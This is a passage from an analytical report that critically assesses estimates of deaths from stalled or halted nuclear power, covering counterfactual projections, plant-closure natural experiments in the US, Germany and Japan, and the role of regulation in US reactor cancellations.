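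The resulting costs are hard to believe. With the extra reactors of the Accelerating case, an American reactor would have cost $177 per kilowatt in 2015 and a French one $89, in 2010 dollars. At the French price, a 1-gigawatt reactor would cost $89 million. The actual costs were $3,881 and $4,797 per kilowatt.

In the journal article, Lang replies that there was no physical or technical reason for the early rates to end. He notes that the cost of American air travel fell by 27% per doubling from 1960 to 2013 while flying became far safer, and that estimates for solar panels range from 10% to 47% per doubling. But factories make panels by the million and aircraft by the thousand, whereas a conventional reactor is mostly a large building project. It needs concrete, steel and skilled labour, and building more reactors doesn't make these cheaper. Lang suggests that designs would have become smaller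 and more advanced, which might have got around this problem, though nobody can know.

The Linear case doesn't depend on any of this. It assumes only that builders kept opening 30 GW a year, as they did in the mid-1980s, when costs were already rising. So it is the more useful of Lang's two estimates, even if 30 GW a year is too high.

Poberejsky and Gex project larger reactors instead of cheaper ones. The average new reactor grew from about 100 megawatts in 1960 to about 1 gigawatt in 1980, then stopped growing. They blame Three Mile Island for ending the research that made reactors bigger, and they use patents to estimate how big reactors would otherwise have become. Patents issued in the class for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell from about 250 a year before the accident to about 30 in 1980. Their projection uses a much smaller set of patents from that class, which they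 estimate would have totaled 495 by 2020 without the accident, compared with the actual 156.

A regression on 65 years of data was used to convert patents into megawatts. Each additional patent in this class in a year was associated with new reactors about 6.6 megawatts larger. With the missing patents added, the regression predicts new reactors of about 4,000 megawatts in 2020, over three times their actual size. Assuming these larger reactors raises the estimate of avoidable deaths from 1.23 million to 2.26 million.

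The regression of reactor size on patents should carry no weight. Both series rose until the late 1970s and then levelled off, and any two series that do so will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The regression also uses the wrong patent class, one that mostly covers devices such as nuclear batteries, which get power from radioactive decay. Reactors and nuclear power plants have their own classes, and patents in those two classes have no detectable relationship with reactor size in the same regression. Poberejsky and Gex themselves call the causal effect of patents on capacity "incredibly difficult to model or estimate".

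There is also little reason to think anyone wanted a 4-gigawatt reactor. Reactors stopped getting bigger around 1980 in every country, including those that kept building them. One likely reason is that reactors sometimes shut down without warning, and the rest of the grid has to make up the loss within seconds. This is much harder when one very large reactor shuts down than when one of four ordinary ones does.

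### What the missing reactors would have replaced

Poberejsky and Gex, like Lang, assume that electricity use would have been the same as it actually was. Lang describes this assumption as conservative, because cheap electricity would have brought other benefits. For example, families who cook over wood or coal could have switched to electric stoves and avoided some of the indoor smoke that kills millions of people a year.

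The assumption isn't conservative for power plant pollution, though. If electricity had become as cheap as Lang projects, people would have used a lot more of it, and the additional reactors would have met the new demand while many coal plants kept running. He accepts this in the journal article and calls the complete replacement of coal in his Accelerating case an "unlikely scenario". He expects that the reactors would have avoided less carbon dioxide than he calculates, but perhaps prevented more deaths.

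In the Accelerating case, reactors generate more electricity by 2000 than all the world's coal plants did, and after that they can only replace gas. His totals imply that about 156,000 TWh replaces coal and 30,000 TWh replaces gas. The gas is 16% of the electricity replaced but accounts for only about 1% of the deaths avoided. Because extra reactors save very few lives once coal is gone, the Accelerating case has nearly three times as much extra electricity as the lower projection but prevents only a little over twice as many deaths.

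The choice of fuel matters just as much in the Linear case, where Lang assumes that all the extra nuclear power replaces coal. The Tony Blair Institute notes that cheap gas drew investment away from reactors in many countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Those countries often built gas plants instead of reactors, and a gas plant would have killed far fewer people than a coal plant. In 2015 Lang's extra reactors replace 49% of the world's coal power, which would have required building a great many of them in China and India, where there was little nuclear industry in 1985.

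Poberejsky and Gex assume new reactors would have replaced oil first, then coal, then gas, in order of carbon emissions. Grid operators instead cut back the plants with the most expensive fuel first, which often meant gas before coal, so the assumed order probably exaggerates how much coal an additional reactor would have replaced in any one year. Over decades the order matters less, since utilities would also have built fewer coal plants.

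### From electricity to deaths

Lang's figure of 60 deaths per TWh comes from a 2012 blog post by Brian Wang, a technology writer, not from a pollution study. In the journal article, Lang defends it by listing alternatives, including 99 for India, which covers only three pollutants, and 161 for the world, from an earlier post by Wang. Lang thinks 60 may be too low for the period because coal plants used to be dirtier. The source is poor, but the number falls in the middle of the range from better sources. With the European rate of 28.67 that Kharecha and Hansen used, the Linear case gives 2.0 million deaths, so the choice of rate alone changes the result by a factor of two.

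Poberejsky and Gex calculate deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than per TWh. They derive a rate of 40 from a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that a proposed rule would avoid 617 million tonnes through 2042 and prevent about 1,300 deaths a year. They apply this rate to every year from 1979 to 2020.

Carbon dioxide is a poor proxy for the pollution that kills people, because scrubbers remove sulphur but not carbon dioxide. By Poberejsky and Gex's figures, American power plants emitted about 1.6 Gt in 2020, which at 40 deaths per million tonnes would mean 64,000 deaths. Henneman and colleagues, who tracked the smoke, attributed 1,600 deaths among people over 65 to coal that year. Adding younger people and gas plants would not come close to closing this fortyfold gap. Most of the deaths that Poberejsky and Gex calculate fall in the 2000s and 2010s, so the error affects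 a large part of their total. If the 30.7 Gt came from coal plants that killed 22 people per TWh, roughly the American rate for older people around 2000, the missing reactors would have prevented about 640,000 deaths. The true figure is probably lower, since coal plants became much cleaner after 2010.

Makarin and colleagues instead measured how the air changes when a nuclear plant opens. They used satellite readings of aerosol optical depth, which is how much light the particles in the air block. For each plant that started up between 2001 and 2020, they compared readings over the nearest city before and after the opening, adjusting for changes in population and economic activity. Excluding China, where the effect was larger, aerosol optical depth fell by about 47 units from an average of about 240. There was no sign of a fall before the plants opened, which makes it less likely that governments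 were putting reactors where the air was already improving.

They used a formula from NASA to convert haze into fine particles, and an index from the University of Chicago to convert particles into life expectancy. They multiplied the result by the number of people living nearby to get 816,058 life-years for each plant, then multiplied that by 389 to get 318 million. They warn that this "should not be interpreted literally", mainly because the pollution data begin fifteen years after Chernobyl. They can't say whether the world was worse off overall, because they had no way to estimate the meltdowns the missing reactors might have had.

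The warning is justified for more reasons than those given. The 389 figure counts reactors, but 816,058 life-years is the effect of a whole plant, and American plants have 1.7 reactors on average. If the unbuilt plants were similar, 389 reactors would make up about 226 plants, and the total would fall to about 184 million life-years.

The conversion to life expectancy also exaggerates the loss to date. People gain the full life expectancy benefit of clean air only if they breathe it all their lives, but the average missing reactor would have run for only about 19 years by 2024. The total therefore includes decades of harm that hasn't happened yet. Many of the plants that opened after 2001 were also in Asia, so the measured effect may be a poor guide to Britain or the United States, where the air was cleaner.

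The total of 318 million life-years appears far too high. By the European figures, coal causes the loss of 122 life-years per TWh and nuclear power 9, so a 1-gigawatt reactor that replaces coal saves about 890 life-years a year. If 389 such reactors had each run for 19 years, they would have saved about 6.6 million life-years, or about a fiftieth of that total. The European figures are old and probably too low for the world as a whole, but not by a factor of fifty.

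### Fossil fuel interests and older reactors

Most of the paper by Makarin and colleagues examines who made use of the fear that followed Chernobyl. They identified 381 fossil fuel firms that had donated to American election campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other firms, these gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle and about 49% more over the following decade, and after Fukushima their donations rose by 145%. The increases after Chernobyl are only weakly statistically significant. They came mostly from firms starting to donate, and the amounts per donor did not clearly change.

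The link between donations and votes is stronger. In 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills, donations from fossil fuel firms were associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes after Chernobyl but not before, and the effect was concentrated in bills with close votes. The comparison follows the same politicians over time, which rules out the explanation that the firms always gave to opponents of nuclear power. The firms may still have given more to politicians who were already turning against it.

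The team looked at the three largest daily newspapers in each American state for several months before and after the accident, and had ChatGPT classify the articles. Papers with twice as much fossil fuel advertising before the accident increased their anti-nuclear coverage by about 20% more. Fossil fuel companies didn't buy more advertising after the accident, so the most likely explanation is that editors were wary of upsetting existing advertisers. But papers in coal and oil regions may also have had readers who disliked nuclear power, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

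In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs. After Chernobyl, these MPs gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.02 speeches a month for all MPs. MPs with other union sponsors showed no such increase, and the miners' MPs didn't speak more about health or hospitals, which suggests they were defending coal jobs rather than public safety. But the increase began only in 1987, as an election approached. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear power, so it is unclear whether the speeches had any effect.

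This is decent evidence that rival industries took advantage of the accident. But Makarin and colleagues don't link any donation, article or speech to a cancelled reactor, and in the United States most of the damage had already happened. If lobbying did matter, part of the stall would be due to competitors who stood to gain from public fear rather than to an honest misjudgement of risk, which would change what "excess caution" means.

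When a country stops building reactors, it tends to keep its existing ones running for longer. The team found that after Chernobyl, reactors in democracies became 3.75 years older on average, relative to those in other countries. They used a database of accidents and smaller incidents from 1950 to 2014 to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and generation. They found that risk rises with age at an increasing rate, and that old designs are riskier than new ones at any age. By this estimate, the stall increased the predicted risk per reactor in democracies by about a quarter of the average level.

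That is a cost of refusing new reactors, but the finding concerns small incidents, and there have been too few meltdowns to test whether the pattern holds for them. Total risk also depends on the number of reactors as well as the risk per reactor.

### What is left under cautious assumptions

The estimates differ mainly because of how many reactors each researcher adds, then because of what those reactors replace, and then because of the death rate. The table below applies the European rates of 28.67 deaths per TWh for coal and 2.82 for gas to three amounts of missing electricity. The middle row cuts Lang's building rate to 15 GW a year, which reduces the missing electricity to roughly a third because the world added almost that much for a few years after 1985. The last row converts the Tony Blair Institute's carbon figure into electricity, about 28,000 TWh if the reactors replaced coal and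 48,000 TWh if they replaced gas.

| Missing electricity | Deaths if it replaced coal | Half coal, half gas | Deaths if it replaced gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang's Linear case, 69,000 TWh | 2.0 million | 1.1 million | 195,000 |
| Half that building rate, about 23,000 TWh | 660,000 | 360,000 | 65,000 |
| Tony Blair Institute, 28,000–48,000 TWh | 790,000 | 550,000 | 135,000 |

The European death rates are probably too low for much of the world. Lang's rates of 60 deaths per TWh for coal and 4 for gas, with an even split between the two, would give about 740,000 deaths at half the building rate and 1.1 million with the Tony Blair Institute's figure. An estimate of several hundred thousand to about 1.5 million extra deaths over three decades, along with 20 to 30 Gt of extra carbon dioxide, therefore seems defensible. Anyone who cites Lang's 9.5 million deaths or the 318 million life-years should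 include the objections to them.

None of the four estimates properly accounts for accidents at the extra reactors. Lang's Linear case roughly doubles the world's cumulative nuclear output up to 2009, so at the historical accident rate it would mean something like another Chernobyl and another Fukushima. The top of the range for Chernobyl is about 60,000 deaths. Another accident that deadly would barely change a total of 2 million deaths avoided, but it would offset almost all of the 65,000 avoided if builders had worked at half the rate and the reactors had replaced only gas.

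## What happened when working reactors were shut

All four projections had to assume what the missing reactors would have replaced. When a working reactor closes, researchers can measure what replaces it. A sudden closure is a *natural experiment*, an event that lets them compare affected places with unaffected ones, or one place before and after, almost as in a trial. Economists have studied closures in the Tennessee Valley, California, Germany and Japan in this way.

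### The Tennessee Valley, 1985

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned US power company, ran the country's largest electricity system in 1985. Both of its nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, stopped operating that year. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the effects on air quality and newborn babies. *Nature Energy* published a later version of the paper in 2017.

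Severnini blames the shutdowns on tougher inspections after Three Mile Island, but the inspectors had reason for concern. They recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and TVA stopped its three reactors in March 1985 after trouble with the instruments that measured the water level in one of them. At Sequoyah, a contractor who checked the plant ahead of an inspection concluded that operators could not safely shut down its two reactors in an accident. TVA stopped both that August. Sequoyah stayed shut until November 1988, and Browns Ferry stayed shut for about five years. So the shutdowns aren't a clear case of excess caution, whatever their consequences.

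The two plants had been making about 1.8 TWh a month. Severnini compared the monthly output of TVA's coal plants in the 18 months before and after the shutdown, allowing for temperature and rainfall. Rainfall mattered because a drought had cut TVA's hydropower by about 5 TWh in 1985, and coal plants also had to replace that. He found that coal replaced the lost nuclear electricity roughly one for one. One coal plant, Paradise in Kentucky, raised its output by about 90% and supplied about a quarter of the replacement.

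To measure the effect on babies, Severnini grouped counties by how much more power their coal plants generated after the shutdown. He used counties whose plants hardly changed as the comparison. He took the change in birth weight in each affected group and subtracted the change in the comparison counties over the same months. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed birth weight equally in all the counties. The data cover almost 56,000 births.

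In the county around Paradise, birth weight fell by about 134 grams relative to the comparison counties, from an average of 3,267 grams. Roughly a third of the fall came from pregnancies being about four days shorter, and the rest from slower growth in the womb. Severnini's paper and Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* both report a 5.4% fall, though 134 grams is only about 4% of the average. The higher figure comes from a separate regression on the logarithm of birth weight, which measures proportional changes, so the same loss in grams counts for more in a small baby.

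The timing is consistent with pollution being the cause. Babies born in the first three months after the shutdown, who had spent most of the pregnancy in cleaner air, were no lighter. Those born in the next three months were 97 grams lighter, and those born in the three months after that were 146 grams lighter. Severnini also repeated the analysis with an imaginary shutdown in March 1979 and found no general change in air quality or birth weight.

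But the result comes from one county. Coal output also rose around the Cumberland plant (by 302 gigawatt-hours a month, against 431 at Paradise), and particle pollution rose about as much as it did around Paradise, yet birth weight did not fall. Severnini suggests there may be a safe level of about 50 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, because the air around Paradise went above that and the air around Cumberland stayed below it. Two counties are far too few to establish a threshold, and Severnini himself calls the inference primitive. Something else could have lowered birth weight near Paradise in those months.

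The comparison group is also an odd match, because more than half of all the births in the data are from the county that includes Memphis, a large city. Severnini reports similar results without that county. His estimate is still much larger than other researchers' estimates. By his conversion of their results, 10 more micrograms of particles would cut birth weight by 18 to 42 grams, while his own figures work out to about 110. The shift to coal is well established and some harm to babies is plausible, but his estimate of 134 grams is probably too high.

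### San Onofre, 2012

The San Onofre nuclear plant, between Los Angeles and San Diego, generated about 16 TWh a year, roughly 8% of California's electricity. In January 2012 its operators shut down one reactor after finding a small leak in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. The other reactor was already off for refuelling. Investigators found thousands of tubes wearing out early in the steam generators of both reactors. The company that ran the plant asked the regulator for permission to restart one reactor at reduced power. After eight months without a decision, the company closed the plant for good in June 2013.

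California's gas plants generated 2.6 TWh a month more in 2012 than in 2011, but only about 1.5 TWh of that replaced output from San Onofre. Most of the rest replaced hydropower lost to a dry year, so simply comparing the two years would overstate how much the closure increased gas generation. Davis and Hausman (2015), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, separated the two effects using hourly data on 184 generating units, nearly all of them gas-fired.

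The demand on these units varies enormously from hour to hour. Davis and Hausman calculated each unit's average output at each level of total demand on the group in the 21 months before the closure. Losing San Onofre's 2,150 megawatts affects the gas plants in the same way as demand rising by 2,150 megawatts in every hour. The earlier data therefore show which units would run more, and by how much. Any difference between this prediction and the units' actual output in the following year shows where limits on the grid changed which units ran.

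Plants inside California, mostly burning gas, filled most of the gap left by San Onofre. Imports from other states might have covered about a quarter of it on average, but almost none at the times of highest demand. The extra generation cost about $63,000 an hour. Another $4,500 an hour came mostly from limits on the power lines between the north and south of the state, which meant that expensive plants near Los Angeles had to run while cheaper northern ones stood idle. Closing San Onofre saved about $28,000 an hour in fuel and similar expenses, so the net cost over the first twelve months was $351 million. Davis and Hausman are confident about most of this, but they advise caution about the $40 million due to the grid, since some years without a closure show changes almost as large.

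Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tonnes over the same twelve months. Davis and Hausman value this at $316 million, using the US government's figure of $35 a tonne. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides rose too, but gas plants emit so little of them that the cost was small by comparison.

Keeping San Onofre open would have cost about $340 million a year for staff, maintenance and other fixed expenses, almost exactly what the replacement power cost. Davis and Hausman conclude that closing it probably made sense for the company, but that the answer is less clear when carbon emissions are included. Their figures are also based on very cheap gas, and at 2007 prices the replacement power would have cost about twice as much.

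The closure may have cost electricity buyers more than these figures suggest. *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown* estimates that it raised California's hourly market price by $6 to $9 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average price of $32 in the year after the closure. Every plant selling at the market price receives the increase, even if its own costs haven't changed, so much of the extra money would have gone to other power companies as profit. The estimate looks high compared with Davis and Hausman's work, in which a small rise in demand hardly changes the cost of the most expensive plant running, except at peak times.

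### Germany after 2011

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. A 2002 law limited how long its reactors could run, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government gave them extra years in 2010. After the accident in March 2011, the same government reversed itself, shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Unlike San Onofre's reactors, Germany's had no fault that forced them to close, so this is the clearest case of a government shutting working plants out of caution.

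Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures up to the point where Germany had lost more than half of its nuclear capacity. They applied machine learning to hourly power plant data to estimate how much each plant runs under given conditions, such as high demand or strong wind. They then predicted how much each plant would have run if the closed reactors had still been working, and took the difference between that prediction and what happened as the effect of the phase-out. They found that coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

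The best-known figure from this work, 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, comes from a 2019 working paper. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its abstract. The working paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths. The version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022 puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that still comes from pollution deaths, but the abstract no longer gives a number of deaths.

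The money total could have changed even if the team found just as many deaths, because economists assume a value for each death. The working paper's figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, which is close to the value American agencies use, while European governments usually assume less. At €2.5 million each, the 1,100 deaths would cost €2.8 billion a year, and at €7 million they would cost €7.7 billion, so the choice of value alone could account for nearly the whole range. Jarvis and colleagues may also have revised their estimate of the deaths, so anyone who cites the 1,100 should say that it comes from the working paper.

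Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could think the phase-out worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the risk or the cost of an accident. For example, if closing the reactors cost €5 billion a year and the worst plausible accident would cost €500 billion, the reactors would need to have a 1% chance of such an accident every year for the closures to break even.

Defenders of Germany's phase-out argue that coal did not replace the reactors in the long run. Coal plants ran more in the first years after 2011, but coal power then fell sharply, and by the early 2020s renewables generated about half of the country's electricity.

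Jarvis and colleagues, however, compare Germany with an imagined Germany that kept its reactors. With those reactors as well as the new wind and solar farms, it would have burned less coal than the real one did. The rise in net imports is relative to the same imagined Germany. Because the real one exported more electricity than it imported for most of the 2010s, the rise mostly means that it exported less than it otherwise would have. Plants in other countries then ran more, and some of the pollution moved abroad. Germany became a net importer in 2023, the year its last reactors closed.

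A better argument for the phase-out is that renewables would have grown more slowly without it. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that passed the 2002 law had also expanded Germany's subsidies for wind and solar power in 2000. Investors might have built less if they had expected the reactors to keep supplying cheap power for decades. If so, part of the later fall in coal should count in favour of the phase-out, but nobody has a good way of measuring how much. This argument does little to justify the first few years, because the reactors and the coal plants both existed in 2011 and Germany could choose which to run.

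The European Union caps carbon dioxide emissions from power plants, much as the United States capped sulphur dioxide, so emissions probably rose less in Europe as a whole than in Germany. The European cap does not cover the sulphur and soot that caused most of the deaths.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who leads Merkel's old party, called Germany's nuclear phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. He argued that Germany no longer had enough generating capacity and should at least have kept its existing reactors for longer. He also claimed that only permanent subsidies could bring energy prices back to an acceptable level, and that the government couldn't afford them for long. Few people expect the closed reactors to restart soon. Belgium's parliament repealed that country's phase-out law in May 2025, in time to save some of its reactors, though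 three older ones still closed that year.

Merz complains about supply and price, while Jarvis and colleagues find that most of the cost came from air pollution. His change of mind shows how the politics have shifted since 2011, but it is not independent evidence about how many people died.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's case shows that closing reactors can cause deaths by means other than air pollution. After the Fukushima accident, all of the country's nuclear plants stopped, and power companies replaced them with more expensive fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The precautionary principle is the idea that society should hold back from something that might do serious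 harm, even without proof that it will.

The effect of prices on consumption is usually hard to measure because each affects the other. A cold winter, for example, raises both the demand for heating and the price of power. Neidell and colleagues could avoid much of this problem because the accident, not a change in demand, raised prices. Japan's regional power companies had relied on reactors to different degrees, so prices rose more in some places than in others. But the government also asked people to save electricity after the accident, and some households may have turned the heating down because of that request, not their bills.

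In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues compared the deaths from higher prices with those from the accident. Radiation is projected to kill 130 people eventually, and the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232. If the estimates from the places they studied hold for the whole country, deaths from higher prices would probably pass that combined total within four years, an average of at least 340 a year. That figure excludes deaths from the extra air pollution, and the higher prices lasted beyond the end of the study.

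Neidell and colleagues concluded from this that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown came after the accident, so it could only prevent future ones. The useful comparison is between the deaths it caused and the deaths that another accident might have caused, multiplied by the chance of one. That chance may have looked quite high in 2011, when nobody yet knew how many other Japanese plants could withstand a large tsunami.

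The evacuation deaths can't be attributed entirely to the accident either, because the evacuation was itself a precaution against radiation. If they are counted as deaths from caution, only the 130 projected deaths are left to attribute to the accident. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), has a more neutral title, and its abstract reports the deaths in cold weather without comparing them with deaths from the accident.

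### A simulation of closing every American reactor

In *Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk*, Freese, Chossiere and colleagues (2023) simulated closing all of the reactors in the United States. They built a dispatch model, which works out which power plants would run to meet demand, and removed the reactors from it. They put the resulting emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from each generating unit into a second model, which simulates how chemicals move and react in the air, to estimate how much ozone and fine-particle pollution people would breathe.

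In the simulation, coal, gas and oil plants made up for the reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* (2023), the extra pollution would cause about 5,200 deaths in one year. The air would get worse mainly along the East Coast, where most of the reactors are. Black communities would breathe the most extra pollution because many are near fossil fuel plants.

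Freese and colleagues also ran the model with the larger amount of renewable power they expected by 2030, and the extra deaths fell to 260 a year, according to HealthDay. The country would still lose something by closing the reactors, because if they stayed open, the same wind and solar farms could push more coal and gas off the grid.

The estimate depends on the dispatch model's assumptions about how operators run the grid, and no one can check it against a real event. But it covers the whole United States, which no natural experiment of this kind has done.

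### What a closure can show

The table puts the cases on a common scale. Neither Severnini nor Davis and Hausman counted deaths, so the figures in the first two rows are the lost electricity multiplied by death rates from earlier in the report. Those rates are about 22 deaths per TWh for American coal around 2000, which covers only people over 65, and 2.82 for European gas. Japan is missing because the deaths Neidell and colleagues measured came from the price of electricity rather than from pollution.

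| Case | Nuclear output lost per year | What replaced it | Extra deaths per year | Deaths per TWh lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley, 1985 | 22 TWh | Coal | About 480 (rate applied) | 22 |
| San Onofre, 2012 | 16 TWh | Mostly gas | About 45 (rate applied) | 2.8 |
| Germany after 2011 (2019 working paper) | 50–80 TWh | Mostly coal and imports | 1,100 | 14–22 |
| All US reactors, existing grid (simulation) | Over 700 TWh | Coal, gas and oil | 5,200 | About 7 |
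| All US reactors, renewables expected by 2030 (simulation) | Over 700 TWh | Not broken down | 260 | About 0.4 |

The German range is rough. The low end of the lost output counts only the 6.3 gigawatts that stopped in 2011, and the high end assumes 10 gigawatts, about half of the country's nuclear capacity.

These results support the projections in one respect. Lang, Poberejsky and Gex, and Kharecha and Hansen all assumed that each unit of nuclear electricity replaces a unit from fossil fuels, and in the short run that is close to what happened in the Tennessee Valley and California. Coal filled most of the gap where there was spare coal capacity, which supports using high death rates for the 1980s. Japan fits less well, because people there used less electricity when the reactors stopped. The projections hold electricity use fixed, so they leave out any deaths like those in Japan, among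 people who couldn't afford enough heating because electricity cost more without the extra reactors.

The closures are much weaker evidence of what happened over forty years in countries that stopped building reactors. After a sudden closure, only existing plants can replace the lost power. Severnini chose a window of 18 months partly because a coal plant takes about two years to build, so his results reflect existing plants running harder. A utility that decides not to build a reactor has years to choose something else. In 1975 that was often a new coal plant that would run for decades, in 1995 it was usually a gas plant, and now it may be a wind farm. The gas that replaced San Onofre in 2012 therefore doesn't show what an American utility would have built in place of a reactor it cancelled in the 1970s.

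The effects of a closure also tend to shrink as the grid adapts. When Davis and Hausman extended their study by five months, the effects they attribute mainly to limited power lines were somewhat smaller, which they had expected as companies began to invest in the grid. Germany's coal plants now make much less electricity than in 2011, so multiplying 1,100 deaths a year by the number of years since then would probably overstate the total. The harm can last longer when a country never builds a reactor, because a coal plant built in its place may pollute for forty years.

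Cost is the other big difference between closing a working reactor and deciding not to build one. Most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the plant, and the owners at San Onofre and in Germany had already spent that money, so closing could save only the running costs. A government deciding in 1980 whether to allow a new reactor had to count the full cost and consider what else the money could buy. Closing a sound reactor early can therefore be a clear waste even in a country where building a new one would not have been worth the money.

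## Whether caution stopped construction in the United States

The United States is the best place to test whether caution caused the stall, because its utilities built more reactors than those of any other country, cancelled more than half of the ones they ordered, and left detailed records of what they spent. An explanation has to cover both why utilities stopped ordering reactors and why they abandoned so many that were already half built.

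### What had gone wrong before 1979

A New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale American plant from General Electric in 1963, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016). Other utilities soon ordered bigger reactors. They rushed to build them before they had learned much from running the small ones, and began some with as little as 10% of the design finished, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a 2011 post by Koomey and fellow energy researcher Nathan Hultman. Builders who pour concrete before the drawings are done will have to redo some of the work whatever the regulator does. Costs were rising fast well before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1978, the year before the accident, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published a history of the industry subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*.

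The rules were also tightening. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider environmental effects at every stage of licensing. The political scientist Roger Pielke recounts in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. So even if Three Mile Island came too late to explain the decline, earlier caution could explain some of it.

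Growth in electricity demand then slowed sharply, from about 7% a year since around 1960 to around 3% after the oil shock of 1973. This badly hurt utilities, because a plant took ten years to build. At 7% a year, a utility planning in 1973 would have expected to sell 125% more electricity by 1985. At 3%, it would have sold only 43% more, about a third of the growth it was building for.

The official forecasts were even further off. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need the output of 3,000 large reactors. About 500 would have supplied actual average consumption, according to Scientific American. The Nixon administration's plan for energy independence called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000.

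Utilities ended up with far more capacity than they needed. They normally aim to have 15% to 20% more than the highest demand they expect. Koomey and Hultman found a margin of 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. Interest rates also rose, peaking at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. High rates hurt nuclear plants more than other kinds, because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

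Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. After 1978, they ordered no more for about 30 years. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 happened after orders had already collapsed, but it may have prevented a recovery.

### The argument over cancellations

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that the later cancellations were more numerous and more serious. Between 1980 and 1984, utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with 3 before the accident.

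Both counts can be right. Nearly all of the early cancellations must have been of reactors whose construction had not begun, which are fairly cheap to drop. A utility that abandons a half-built reactor loses everything it has spent on the site, so it will do this only if finishing looks even worse. Something had clearly made finishing look much worse by the early 1980s, and the new safety rules that followed the accident are an obvious possible cause.

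But those were also the years of 20% interest rates and the largest surplus of capacity, so we can't tell from timing alone which was to blame. Poberejsky and Gex argue that demand can't have been the problem, because utilities had 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident. That doesn't follow, since utilities had planned most of those reactors when they still expected 7% growth. Utilities finished 52 of the 94 and cancelled the rest.

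Some of the cancellations had little to do with safety rules or the accident. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants on three sites with three different reactor designs, and the project ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history. Poberejsky and Gex themselves cite it as an example of the industry expanding too fast.

Koomey and Hultman provide the best evidence that the Three Mile Island accident did real damage, though they doubt that it was the main cause. For reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, the shortest construction times stayed at about five years. They rose steeply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. One explanation is that the reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 had their concrete and pipework in place by 1980, so changing them meant tearing out finished work, while builders of later plants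 could still change the drawings. Koomey and Hultman call this suggestive but not conclusive, because the slump in demand affected the same reactors and some owners deliberately slowed the work.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, stopped issuing construction permits. Poberejsky and Gex call this a de facto moratorium. It probably mattered less than the term suggests, because no utility was placing new orders.

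Koomey and Hultman conclude that slower demand, high interest rates, bad management, lost public trust and competition from other power companies together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. They add that nobody will probably ever know exactly how much each contributed. Their conclusion seems right for new orders. For the 42 reactors under construction, Poberejsky and Gex argue more convincingly that the 1979 accident made a difference, though they haven't shown how large it was.

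### How regulation made reactors expensive

Three Mile Island was a single accident, but the regulation that people blame for the stall built up over two decades. That regulation raised costs in several ways, some much more important than others.

The most expensive practice was probably changing the requirements while a plant was under construction. According to Charles Komanoff, an energy economist whose *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) is still a standard source, the number of regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, a count that Pielke repeats. If a new guide required stronger pipe supports, for example, engineers had to redo the calculations and crews had to remove supports they had already welded, while the electricians due in the same room waited.

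Pielke cites Lovering and colleagues (2016), who found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Because that figure excludes interest, Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework. Rework surely caused some of it, but costs had already been rising for years, so the comparison also includes the effects of whatever else was raising them.

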